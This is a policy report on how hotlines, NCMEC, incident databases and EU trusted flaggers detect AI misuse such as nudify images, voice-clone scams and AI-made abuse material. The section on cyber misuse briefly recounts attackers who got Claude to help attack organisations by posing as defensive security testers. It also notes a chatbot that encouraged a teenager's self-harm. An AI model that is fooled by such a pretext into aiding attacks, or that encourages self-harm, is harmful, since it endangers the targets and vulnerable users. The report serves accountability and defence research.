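# Civil society organisations in the detection of and response to AI misuse: funding, access and accountability

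## Who looks for AI misuse and where civil society organisations fit

AI misuse is a person's use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause harm. For example, a teenager uses a "nudify" app to turn a photo of a classmate into a fake nude image and sends it round the school. A scammer clones a young man's voice from a recording and uses it to ring his parents and plead for money. Euronews reported in *Greece* (2026) that in September 2026 Greek police broke up a gang that cloned relatives' voices to get cash.

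Misuse is only one way AI does harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, covers three kinds of risk, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists as malicious use, malfunctions and the wider social effects of mass adoption. A chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose has malfunctioned, but nobody has misused it. A pupil who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate for a laugh is a borderline case, because the pupil may not think of it as harming anyone. This report counts it as misuse because the image is itself the harm.

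Nobody knows how much AI misuse occurs. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), published in February, estimates that people turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some of those countries, that was one child in 25. The estimate is scaled up from a survey of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, so it leaves out any child who never learned of the image or did not want to talk about it. The best-known figure for fraud is from the United States, where the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It found 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million out of nearly $21 billion for all cyber-enabled crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). "Distress scams", in which a cloned voice begs for help, accounted for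 more than $5 million of the AI-related losses, as SecureWorld reported in *FBI*. The AI figures include only losses that people noticed and reported, and that someone recognised as involving AI.

### Five groups, each with a partial view

AI developers have the first chance to detect misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask for and what the model produces, so it can refuse a request to undress someone in a photo and close the account of a user who keeps trying. It cannot see what happens to an image after the user saves it. It also cannot see what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a private computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out these models as making it especially hard to trace an image back to its maker.

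Online platforms, which store and publish what users post, see the image when it starts to spread. They know which account posted it and how far it travelled, and they receive complaints from users. They can find further copies of a known file by hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints. This doesn't work for a new image from a nudify app, because its fingerprint is not on any list yet. Software may also recognise nudity in a picture but be unable to tell that the girl in it never posed.

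The police mostly learn of AI misuse from victims. Once a case is open, they can seize a phone, demand records and arrest someone, as the Greek police did. Developers, platforms and charities lack these powers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both individuals and institutions hesitate to report AI fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, and concludes that there need to be several ways for incidents to come to light.

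Regulators look at companies more than at single images. They check whether a platform handles complaints properly or a developer meets its legal duties, and they can demand documents and impose fines. They tend to act late. In 2024, Coldicutt argued in *People Not Code* that UK lawmakers and regulators had waited for harm to reach a crisis point before acting on child safety online, data protection and financial fraud. She attributes this to a system that responds to harms a large part of the population already suffers and has few ways to take in earlier, weaker signals.

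Coldicutt would look for those signals in the fifth group, civil society organisations. Here the term means non-profit bodies independent of government and business, such as hotlines, charities, watchdogs and consumer groups. Coldicutt's definition is much broader and includes trade unions, faith groups and parents who organise a campaign. Some of these bodies hear from victims who would not go to the police, or who do not know whether what happened to them is a crime. Others search for misuse themselves. Civitates' *February 2026 newsletter* (2026) reports that the Spanish foundation Maldita.es tracked 550 TikTok accounts that had posted thousands of AI-generated videos, with over 89 million views between them, a pattern nobody could have seen from a single clip. These organisations cannot make a company hand over anything, and they usually see platforms and AI models only from outside.

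The first person to learn of AI misuse is often a friend, parent or teacher, who belongs to none of the five groups and may not know what to do next. Banerji (2026), in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, reported new data showing that many educators are not well-versed in the risks of deepfakes. The response therefore depends a good deal on whether that first person can find someone who understands these risks.

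### From detection to a regulator

The work of dealing with a case of misuse falls into five steps:

- Detect: someone comes across a harmful item, or spots a pattern across many items.
- Verify: someone establishes what it is, whom it shows, where it is and which law it appears to break.
- Notify: someone tells a company or authority that is able to act.
- Respond: the company or authority decides what to do, which may be nothing.
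- Escalate: if the response fails, or the same failure keeps recurring, someone takes the matter to a regulator.

In the European Union, the rules for the last three steps come largely from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online services, including how they handle reports of illegal content. Anyone may send a platform such a report, called a notice, about a specific item on its service. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA there. The Coordinator also awards trusted flagger status to organisations with proven expertise in recognising illegal content, and Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to their notices. Hotlines, which existed before trusted flaggers, take reports of illegal content from the public, assess them and pass them to platforms, hosting companies or the police. Some hotlines are also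 trusted flaggers.

Children of the Digital Age's *Sexual Deepfakes in Schools and the Challenges of Reporting Abuse* (2026) opens with a pupil who arrives on Monday morning without knowing that a fake sexual image of them has gone round the class over the weekend. Some classmates have forwarded it and others have joked about it. Suppose that this happens in an EU country and that a classmate has also posted the image on a social network. The misuse is detected when a friend shows the pupil the post. The pupil's mother finds a hotline and sends it the link. An analyst there checks that the image is sexual, that it shows a child and that the post is still up, and considers whether national law treats such an AI-made image as child sexual abuse material. UNICEF says that it is child sexual abuse material and calls on governments to extend their legal definitions, because not all of them have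 done so. The analyst then sends a notice to the platform, which alone decides what happens to the post. UNICEF wants platforms to remove such images immediately, not days after a report. If the platform does nothing, the mother or the hotline can complain to the Digital Services Coordinator about the platform's conduct as well as the image. Meanwhile, the police may be trying to find out who made it.

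The mother in this case could have sent the notice herself, so a hotline is not strictly necessary. A hotline adds an analyst who knows the law and what a platform needs to be told, and if the hotline is a trusted flagger, its notices get priority. The DSA's notice rules for online platforms cover what a service shows to the public but not copies in a private class chat, so dealing with those is left to the school, the police and the pupils themselves.

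A phone scam that uses a cloned voice leaves no post to take down, and by the time anyone has verified the fraud, the money has usually gone. Banks and police do most of the work on these scams, and a charity's notice to a platform helps only where the scam also uses adverts or fake profiles. The importance of civil society organisations therefore varies a good deal with the kind of misuse.

### What European law takes for granted

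No law requires anyone to run a hotline. The DSA places duties on companies and public authorities, while civil society organisations take part by choice. Those that want trusted flagger status must apply, show that they are competent and independent of platforms, and publish a detailed report every year. Article 22 provides no funding for this work. Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what their users post or to look for illegal activity. Many platforms search voluntarily, but much of the system operates only after someone outside the company sends a notice.

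These provisions have led to a recurring claim in the European debate that the law assumes civil society will investigate and report but does not guarantee it the means to do so. The European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports organisations working on AI, makes the claim most directly. In *Closing the expertise gap*, published in February 2026 with Civitates, another group of foundations, it writes that Europe's new technology rules are "founded on the assumption that civil society will be an investigator and watchdog". The Fund adds that too few organisations have the skills and capacity for the role. It wants the EU to provide long-term money from its next multiannual budget and to pass on some of the fees and fines it collects under the DSA. In *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap*, Civitates expects the DSA and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, to fall short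 of what they could achieve unless civil society gathers evidence. Claudio Cesarano, who runs Civitates' technology programme, asks who is paying for that work.

Both bodies have a stake in the answer, since together they finance more than 80 organisations and would like governments to share the cost. Their view still deserves consideration, and the European Commission has expressed a similar one. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has spoken of civil society's "crucial role" in scrutinising how the DSA works, and the Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* calls the flaggers a crucial part of the strategy against illegal content. But the assumption that the DSA needs civil society organisations is inferred from how the law divides the work, and no rule states it. On paper, the DSA could function without them, relying on notices from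 ordinary users and investigations by regulators. Whether it would function well is an empirical question, and the funders assert their answer more than they demonstrate it.

Their claim also covers more than AI misuse. Civitates gives three examples of what watchdogs have uncovered. Dutch tax authorities used algorithms that racially profiled people when looking for childcare benefit fraud, the delivery company Glovo tracked its workers outside their shifts, and people made sexualised images with Grok, the image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI. Only the last is misuse in the sense used here, because in the other two an institution did harm with its own system. Similarly, most of the 325 proposals that the European AI & Society Fund received for a round of grants on AI accountability dealt with harm by governments, and few with corporate AI systems, according to the Fund's *How ready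 are social and tech justice organisations to test and use*. So even if many civil society organisations work on AI, few may be looking for nudified photos or cloned voices.

Not all trusted flaggers are civil society organisations. The Commission's list had about 70 entries at the end of March 2026, including children's charities and anti-racism groups, but also the Central Bank of Ireland, the Estonian banking association and several private firms that pursue counterfeits. About a third of the entries list intellectual property as an area of expertise, and roughly as many list the protection of minors. None lists AI, so an organisation that handles AI-made images does so under a heading such as cyber violence or scams, which will make this work hard to count.

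Advocates often conflate two questions. The first is what AI misuse would go undetected or unanswered without civil society organisations, and the second is how well equipped those organisations are in money, staff, skills and access. Evidence on one is of little use in answering the other. *There is literally zero funding* (2026), an interview study of trusted flaggers, addresses the second. Its researchers wrote to all 46 flaggers then registered and interviewed people from seven. The interviews show that some flaggers are badly short of money, but not how many, or what platforms would miss without them. On the first question, Civitates says that evidence from civil society strongly supported the Commission's decision in December 2025 to fine the social network X €120 million under the DSA. This suggests that a regulator made real use of outside work, but leaves open whether more than a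 handful of organisations could do work of that standard. The European AI & Society Fund's *Making the AI Act work* (2023) reports that, of nine surveyed organisations involved in the making of the AI Act, only one thought it had the capacity or skills to be ready.

The right remedy for a staff shortage at a civil society organisation depends on how much relies on its work. If much depends on a hotline with three analysts, the shortage is a public problem and somebody should pay to fix it. If platforms find most of the same images themselves, the shortage is mainly a problem for the hotline. The number of notices a hotline sends can't settle this alone, since it may double because abuse has doubled or because the hotline has hired another analyst.

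## How hotlines and watchdogs find AI misuse, and what they cannot see

Hotline analysts find illegal images through reports or their own searches. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the internet, uses both methods. It has tracked AI-made images since early 2023 and publishes figures for most stages of its work, which makes it a useful example of the whole process.

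### An analyst's work, step by step

IWF staff assessed 451,210 reports in 2025, according to the IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*. Analysts created 287,273 of these (64%) themselves by searching forums, image hosts and other places where child sexual abuse material tends to appear. Another 153,485 came from the public, the police, other hotlines and companies that belong to the IWF. The rest came from reporting pages the IWF runs for countries without a hotline, and from two services that let children report images of themselves.

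Only 15% of the 153,485 outside reports led the IWF to act, or 25% including correct reports of pages it already knew about. Many people report adult pornography that uses costumes and captions to make the performers seem younger. Others report pages that are blank by the time an analyst opens them.

Analysts acted on nearly all the reports they had created themselves, because they create one only after finding illegal material. Proactive search therefore accounts for 92% of the 311,610 reports on which the IWF took action. This figure probably overstates the difference between proactive search and public reports. Much of the searching takes place on image-hosting sites, where each picture often has its own web address, so one offender's collection can generate thousands of reports. Public reports also tell analysts where to search. In 2025, members of the public clicked on adverts on mainstream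 social networks and came across companion sites that offered sexual chats with simulated child characters and could also generate illegal images, according to the summary of the IWF's annual report (IWF, 2026).

The IWF has been authorised to search proactively since 2014 and, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026), is one of the only hotlines in the world that can both search and act on public reports. Most other hotlines depend much more on what people happen to report to them.

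Hotline staff then decide whether the material is illegal. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* lists 17 analysts, who search and handle reports, and 14 assessors, who grade images and videos. Five quality staff check their decisions and answer to a different director from the rest of the hotline. An assessor decides whether an image shows a child and how severe the abuse is, using three categories from British sentencing guidelines. For a still image, the assessor also records the age and sex of each child. For a video, the assessor records only the severity, partly to limit how much staff have to watch.

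The ages of older teenagers are the hardest to judge. If an assessor isn't certain the person is under 18, the IWF does not class the image as criminal until someone such as the police, another hotline or the victim confirms the age. In October 2025 it began putting some of these images into a new "exploitative" category, which also covers sexualised pictures that fall just short of the legal threshold. Staff put more than 72,000 images into it in just over two months. So far the IWF has used the category mainly for its own purposes, but it plans to share the information with companies.

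British law makes it easier than in many countries to decide whether to act on an AI-made image. The law treats an image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one. Possessing an image that is plainly a drawing or cartoon is still an offence, under a separate law on "prohibited images". The European Union has no uniform ban, so an analyst in another country may have to leave up a picture that the IWF would act on.

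Analysts can seldom tell any more just by looking whether AI made an image. They used to look for an overly polished appearance, but according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, this stopped working in 2025, when many generated images were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary snapshots. Analysts now record an item as AI-made only if its source or its metadata (information stored in the file, such as the name of the software) indicates it. Sometimes IWF staff recognise the child, and have seen pictures of that victim so often that they can tell the image shows something that never happened.

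The IWF records an AI-made image as a photograph if nothing shows that it is AI-made, and accepts that its count of AI-made material may therefore be too low. In Britain, whether an image is AI-made does not affect its removal, but it matters to the police, who may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist or set aside a picture of a real child in danger because they think it is fake.

The analyst then traces the host, the company on whose servers the material sits. British hosts usually act quickly. The IWF sent them 163 notices in 2025, and 88% of the removals took place within 24 hours, the fastest in one minute. But only 951 of the 310,437 web pages on which it acted that year were hosted in the UK. Bulgaria hosted 28%, the United States 16% and the Netherlands 11%. With foreign hosts, analysts may face a different law, a language they don't speak or a company that gives no address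 for complaints. While they wait, they can add the page to a list that internet providers use to block access. They added an average of 1,212 addresses to it per day. Analysts also describe image hosts that come back almost at once after a removal, under a slightly different name and with the same files.

### Hash matching and the image nobody has seen before

The IWF's system creates a hash, a short string of letters and numbers calculated from the file. Identical files always produce the same hash. A company with the IWF's list of hashes can check each upload against it and block known images without an employee having to look at them. The IWF has recorded over 3.2 million hashes of criminal material since 2015. In a pilot of its Image Intercept tool, participants scanned 12.6 million items and found 16,339 matches, roughly one in 770.

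Changing a single pixel gives a file a completely different hash. Many companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which describe the pattern of light and dark in a picture, so a resized or compressed copy gets a hash close to the original's. Finding a copy this way still requires an original to compare it with.

Neither kind of hash helps with a new image from a nudify app until someone reports it. Once an analyst has confirmed that the image is illegal and added it to the list, services that use the list will block later uploads of it. But if the person who made it runs the app on another holiday photo, the new image must also be reported and confirmed. Before image generators, new abuse material usually required access to a child or a lot of skilled editing. Now anyone with an app can produce it in seconds, and a system built to catch copies is poorly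 suited to that. Some platforms also use classifiers, programs that estimate from the picture alone how likely it is to show abuse, but these make mistakes and their results need checking.

Copies are still a large part of the problem. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit that acts as the national clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 29.4 million images from companies in 2025, of which only 48% were unique, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the material sent to it over 20 years. NCMEC shares 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that use them voluntarily, and its staff review each item at least three times before adding it to the list. Companies in Britain have less choice about using hashes, as Ofcom, the online safety regulator, has extended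 hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

Victims can add hashes to some lists themselves. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs, is for adults who fear that someone will share an intimate image of them. The tool calculates a hash of the image on the person's own phone or computer and sends only the hash to participating platforms. Take It Down, which NCMEC runs, does the same for images that show someone under 18, including AI-made ones. It received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. In Britain, children can use Report Remove, a service of the IWF and the helpline Childline, where an analyst does look at the image.

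Services such as StopNCII have an advantage with new images because a victim can add an image's hash to the list before anyone posts it, for instance when an extortionist has sent it with a threat. Nobody at StopNCII sees the image, so the operator can't confirm what it shows, and each platform has to decide what to do about a match. A more basic difficulty with deepfakes is that the victim needs a copy. Someone who took a nude photo of themselves usually has the file, but a pupil who has only heard that a fake is going round may have nothing to hash. These lists also rely on platforms joining voluntarily, so a site that depends on such images can stay out.

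### What the counts of AI-made images measure

The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, which Desmarais (2026) reported as a rise of 14%. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts found 3,443 AI-made videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. But the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586.

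People probably didn't make fewer AI-generated child sexual abuse images in 2025, when the tools were better and easier to get. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) points out that its total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It adds that several open-source video models came out during the year, and its analysts have the impression that offenders moved from pictures to video, though the IWF doesn't record this. The 8,029 items came from 491 reports, an average of about 16 each, so a few large collections can change the figure for a whole year.

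The same caution applies to the latest count. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. (The annual report gives 4,586 for 2025, which makes little difference.) The count covers only still images, so it is not comparable with the 8,029. The rise is steep, but 2025 was a low year for still images. The IWF found roughly 7,000 in 2024, so the pace in the first half of 2026 was less than double that of two years earlier.

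AI-made items are still a small part of what the IWF handles, making up 1% of the illegal images it recorded in 2025 and about 5% of the videos. Of the AI-made videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of those made without AI. This finding is better founded than the growth rates because it does not depend on how many items analysts came across, although it could still reflect which forums they searched.

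Children's own reports of fake images are also increasing. Report Remove received 420 reports of images that the child believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in the whole of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI. The number of reports does not depend on where analysts search, but it may also rise because more children have heard of the service.

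INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, has a wider reach, with 57 members in 52 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its members handled 8,077 reports of computer-generated CSAM in the first quarter of 2026, 151% more than in the previous quarter, according to Better Internet for Kids, an EU-backed child safety site. This figure is not comparable with the IWF's 6,310, because INHOPE counts reports, each of which may involve many pictures, and "computer-generated" includes animation and other virtual content as well as realistic AI images. In INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026), some members put the increase in virtual content since 2023 at 2,000%, but most of that was animated and similar material. The Irish hotline recorded a 325% rise in reports of computer-generated material in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's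 *Reports of computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose 325% last year*. All of these figures rose, but none measures how much the abuse itself has grown. The IWF states that its findings are not a measure of global prevalence.

### Where a hotline has no view

The IWF cannot see inside encrypted messages or private chats. Its analysts find adverts on the open web that direct buyers to encrypted apps, so they know that trade happens there, but not how much. The IWF cannot help some people who contact it about images of themselves, because the images are in private chats. The Irish hotline warns that material is also moving behind paywalls.

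Hotlines and watchdogs cannot see AI images that never go online, and someone running an open-weight model on a home computer can produce any number of them. Offenders also share customised models that reproduce the likeness of a particular child. On one dark web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts counted 202 such files, some built around known abuse victims and others around child actors or young athletes. The number on private machines is unknown. Hotlines are also limited in the kinds of material they handle. The IWF usually does not assess audio-only recordings, such as a clone of a child's voice, because its powers cover photographs and images that look like photographs.

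### What AI companies report to NCMEC

NCMEC's reports come mostly from online companies, which can see inside their own services. US law requires these companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it, but does not require them to look for it. Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, the public sent about 170,000, less than 1%. Five companies sent more than three quarters.

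Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after it scanned data collected to train its AI models and found matches with known images of real victims. Those images were not made with AI, as a researcher explained on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society after Bloomberg investigated the reports in January 2026. Much of the press concluded from the totals that AI-made abuse images had multiplied more than twentyfold in a year, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes.

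None of the 1.1 million reports gave NCMEC anything to act on, so they could not lead the police to an offender or a child. Amazon said only that the data had come from external sources. It told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that its reports would lack the necessary information (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the volume an outlier and said that it raised questions about where the data came from and what safeguards were in place, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon did well to scan its data and remove what it found, but the number of reports distorted views of the problem for months.

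Without Amazon, some 330,000 reports remain. NCMEC sorts them as follows:

- More than 145,000 concerned users who put an abuse file into an AI tool, or altered one with it, without any text prompt in the report.
- More than 30,000 concerned users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts in an attempt to generate CSAM.
- More than 12,000 concerned further material that companies found in training data.
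- More than 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM.
- More than 3,000 concerned other uses, such as exploitation through chat.
- More than 133,000 mentioned AI but did not contain enough information to say what role it had played.

NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports of possession, generation and attempted generation combined, about an eighth of the headline figure. Even this may be too high, because the largest group could include people who uploaded an old image to a chatbot and got nothing new out of it. McNulty told Bloomberg that, Amazon aside, AI-related reports had come in "really, really small volumes". That fits a comparison with reports of all kinds, since 182,000 is less than 1% of the 21.3 million total. But it is still far more than the 491 AI-related reports at the IWF, which suggests that AI services see many attempts that never result in a public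 image.

Companies are poor at recognising AI-made material in the files they report. Since October 2023 the reporting form has had an option to flag a file as AI-generated. Companies flagged just over 11,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 in files from the same companies. Like the IWF's analysts, NCMEC's staff find it hard to tell a good fake from a photograph, so they will have made mistakes, but they are very unlikely to have been wrong often enough to explain a fourteenfold difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that a non-profit finds things that companies miss, even on their own platforms.

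Amazon is not the only company whose reports lack detail. A useful report normally includes details of the user, the image and a possible location. NCMEC named 12 companies for which more than half of the 2025 reports did not contain enough information to work out where the offence had happened. Besides Amazon AI Services, they included xAI, the image-generation company Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr improved significantly in the early months of 2026 and led to more referrals that police could use, but it has not given figures for the change.

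AI companies and hotlines also detect different people. IWF analysts report that some dark web forums ban members who use hosted AI services for this purpose, because the company might identify them. The companies therefore detect careless or curious users, while hotlines find people who publish the results. An offender who uses an open-weight model at home and shares the results only with people he knows may escape both.

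### Who sees which harm first

Child abuse images are unusual because they are illegal in themselves and are covered by a worldwide network of hotlines and a legal duty to report in the United States. Other forms of AI misuse have few or none of these features. The table shows who tends to notice each kind of misuse first. Its entries are judgements based on how each harm happens, because nobody has measured this across all six kinds.

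| Harm | Who usually sees it first | Evidence they have | What civil society organisations can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images | Hotline analysts and the public on the open web; companies on their own services | The image, its web address, a hash match, account records | A great deal: search, legal assessment, notices and hash lists |
| Intimate deepfakes | The victim, or a friend or classmate | A link or copy, and the victim's knowledge that the picture is false | Advice, notices to platforms and victim-fed hash lists |
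| Election deepfakes | Voters, journalists and fact-checkers | The public post or recording, original footage, a denial by the candidate | Checking the clip and linking accounts that spread it |
| Scams and voice cloning | The target or a relative, then the bank | A payment record, phone numbers, seldom a recording of the voice | Warnings to the public; reports of fake adverts and profiles |
| Harm in private chatbot conversations | The user or family; the developer if its software flags the chat | The chat log on a phone or the company's servers | Support for families; tests of the chatbot from outside |
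| Cyber misuse | The AI developer, or security staff at the victim organisation | Prompts and account activity; traces in a network | Very little while an attack is under way |

Civil society organisations are best at finding AI misuse when the harm is public. An election deepfake has to reach voters to do damage, so anyone can save a copy and compare it with the original. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls were private, but some voters kept recordings and gave them to reporters. A fact-checking organisation can also connect many posts, as Maldita.es did with 550 TikTok accounts. It may find it harder to prove that a particular clip is AI-made, for the same reasons as a hotline, but it often only needs to show that the events in the clip never took place.

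In voice-cloning scams, the most important evidence, the voice itself, disappears when the call ends. A mother who has paid a caller sounding like her son knows how much she lost and to which account, but she can rarely prove that the voice came from a machine rather than a good mimic on a bad line. The FBI's tally of AI-related complaints is therefore partly a count of what people believed had happened to them.

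Private conversations with chatbots are even harder to monitor. The harm in them often involves no misuse, as when a chatbot encourages a vulnerable person to harm themselves. The parents of a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI. Until then, only he and the company could have seen them. Hotline analysts can see what a companion site offers every visitor, which is how the IWF documented illegal images on such services, but they cannot see what an individual user says to it. Outsiders can put their own prompts to a chatbot and count the bad answers, and researchers did something similar with images from Grok. Such tests show what a product can do, but not how often real users get bad answers. For CSAM, the law makes these tests difficult without special permission.

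For cyber misuse, the best public source is the threat reports that AI developers publish about accounts they have closed. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a spying campaign by a group that it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. They then used it to attack about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. No watchdog could have found the campaign, because it left no post, image or complaint.

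OpenAI and Google publish similar reports, which also cover scams and propaganda. These reports are valuable because they show how people use a model before any harm becomes public, but the company chooses the cases. It has good reasons to leave out details that would help attackers or identify users, and worse reasons to leave out cases that its safeguards missed for months. Outsiders can't tell which it has done. Anthropic's account of the spying campaign left out technical details such as server addresses, which other defenders could have used to check it. Threat reports also cannot cover attacks with open-weight models. Only the victim's security staff can notice those attacks, and they may find an intruder without learning that AI was involved.

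### Incident databases and the press

Some non-profits try to combine these separate views by collecting cases of every kind. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors check the submissions and group articles about the same event under one numbered incident. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has a monitor that automatically picks out incidents from the news.

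Such a database is most useful for spotting repetition. A head teacher or police officer dealing with a single nudify case may think it is a freak event. *Harm without limits* mentions a Spanish case with 20 girls as victims and a Romanian one in which a pupil digitally undressed 11 classmates. Compared with each other and with South Korea's 2024 deepfake crisis, which involved hundreds of schools and universities, these cases show the same kind of tool and the same kind of target. A regulator can also look up whether a product has caused trouble before. Hotlines deal with one image at a time and developers know only their own products, so neither is well placed to make these comparisons.

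A case has to reach a journalist before it can enter an incident database built from news reports. Reporters are more likely to hear about a deepfake of a film star than one of a cleaner, and newspapers rarely cover repeated nudify cases in the same county. Victims who want to keep an image private have good reason to avoid the press. Cases in countries with few reporters, or in languages that editors don't read, are easily missed. The number of incidents in a database therefore depends at least as much on what newspapers found interesting that year as on how much AI misuse occurred.

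Press reports can also overstate AI misuse. Between the summer of 2025 and January 2026, a database that relied on news coverage could have recorded a huge increase in AI-made child abuse images reported to NCMEC, citing several respectable articles. Its editors could not have corrected the error themselves, because the articles all relied on the same misunderstood number, and only Amazon and NCMEC knew what it counted.

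## How a trusted flagger's notice works under EU law

After an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, a trusted flagger can notify a company able to remove it. The notice must meet the same requirements as an ordinary user's. Online platforms must give it priority, but neither kind of notice obliges them to remove anything.

### Getting the status

An organisation applies for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator of the member state where it is established. Under Article 22, it must have particular expertise and competence in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content, be independent of any online platform provider, and send its notices diligently, accurately and objectively. The Coordinator awards the status for particular areas of expertise, such as the protection of minors, and platforms are required to prioritise its notices only in those areas. If an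 anti-piracy group comes across a nudified photo of a schoolgirl, it can report the photo, but the platform may treat the report like any other user's.

Only organisations based in the EU can apply for trusted flagger status. This excludes the IWF, which is British, although its analysts probably know more about AI-made abuse images than most organisations with the status.

In Ireland the Coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator. Its *Article 22 Trusted Flaggers Guidance Document* (2024) requires an applicant to send its founding documents, the previous year's audited accounts and copies of its agreements with funders. The applicant must also declare any interests that its members, shareholders and directors have in other bodies, and a director must swear that no funder has attached conditions that would affect the organisation's decisions. To show the quality of its work, the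 applicant sends its rules for appointing flagging staff, details of their qualifications, its written procedures for finding and reporting illegal content, and its policies on corrections and complaints. If it has worked with platforms before, it adds reports or letters of recommendation from them, so platforms may vouch for organisations that have to be independent of them.

The Belgian telecoms regulator, BIPT, separates the more essential documents from optional ones in its *Trusted Flagger Application List of Supporting Documents*, which it describes as unofficial guidance. The essential documents include two years of accounts, a description of all sources of funding, the CVs of the flagging team and proof of the necessary language skills. Applicants also describe how they correct mistakes, for example by having a second person check each notice. They must disclose their ties to the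 state, politicians and political parties, although Article 22 mentions only independence from platforms. The optional documents include an external audit and figures for correct and incorrect notices. It is odd that these figures are optional, since they would be the most direct evidence of accuracy.

Neither country's list requires applicants to assess sample items as a test, or to have any skill in recognising AI-made material. Coordinators therefore have to judge accuracy largely from written procedures and past work. Both lists have an annex, which a group of Coordinators drew up, of areas in which an organisation may claim expertise. These areas include deepfakes that use a person's features without consent.

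Coimisiún na Meán aims to decide within three or four months of receiving a complete application, and gives reasons for its decision. Elsewhere, some Coordinators have approved several organisations within months, while others have backlogs and publish no timetable, according to the *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) by eco, a German association of internet companies that also runs a hotline. The length of the award varies too. Article 22 sets no end date, but Ireland gave its central bank the status for three years, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Trusted flaggers*.

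Once one Coordinator has awarded the status, it is valid throughout the EU. A children's charity approved in Slovenia can send priority notices to a platform based in Ireland without applying again there.

### Who has it

By 6 November 2026, Coordinators had named 90 trusted flaggers in 22 of the 27 member states (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*). They include hotlines, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, anti-discrimination groups, copyright owners and commercial anti-piracy firms. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal have each given the status to a financial supervisor, which uses it to report scams. No police force or EU agency has the status.

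The European Commission's register does not show which trusted flaggers are civil society organisations. Judging by their names, about half of the 71 entries in April 2026 were civil society groups. Most of the others were copyright and anti-counterfeiting groups, commercial firms, trade associations and public institutions. Some are hard to classify. Latvia's child protection flagger is the country's internet industry association, and Someturva, a Finnish service that deals with online harassment, belongs to a company.

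No entry lists AI, so one can only count related headings. Of the 71 flaggers, 32 listed cyber violence or the protection of minors, the most likely headings for nudified photos and AI-made abuse images. About 25 of those 32 were civil society organisations. Another 16 flaggers listed scams or elections, bringing the total to 48, but only about five of the 16 were civil society organisations. Many of the rest were firms and associations that protect brands or copyright and list scams alongside intellectual property. Civil society organisations are therefore well represented where the misuse involves sexual images, but much less so where it involves fraud.

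The figure of 48 is an upper limit on how many flaggers deal with AI misuse, because an organisation may list the protection of minors but seldom see an AI-made image. Additions to the register since April include the Irish Internet Hotline, the Jewish Representative Council of Ireland and a music rights body, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*. Romania's regulator, ANCOM, has added the Jesuit Refugee Service.

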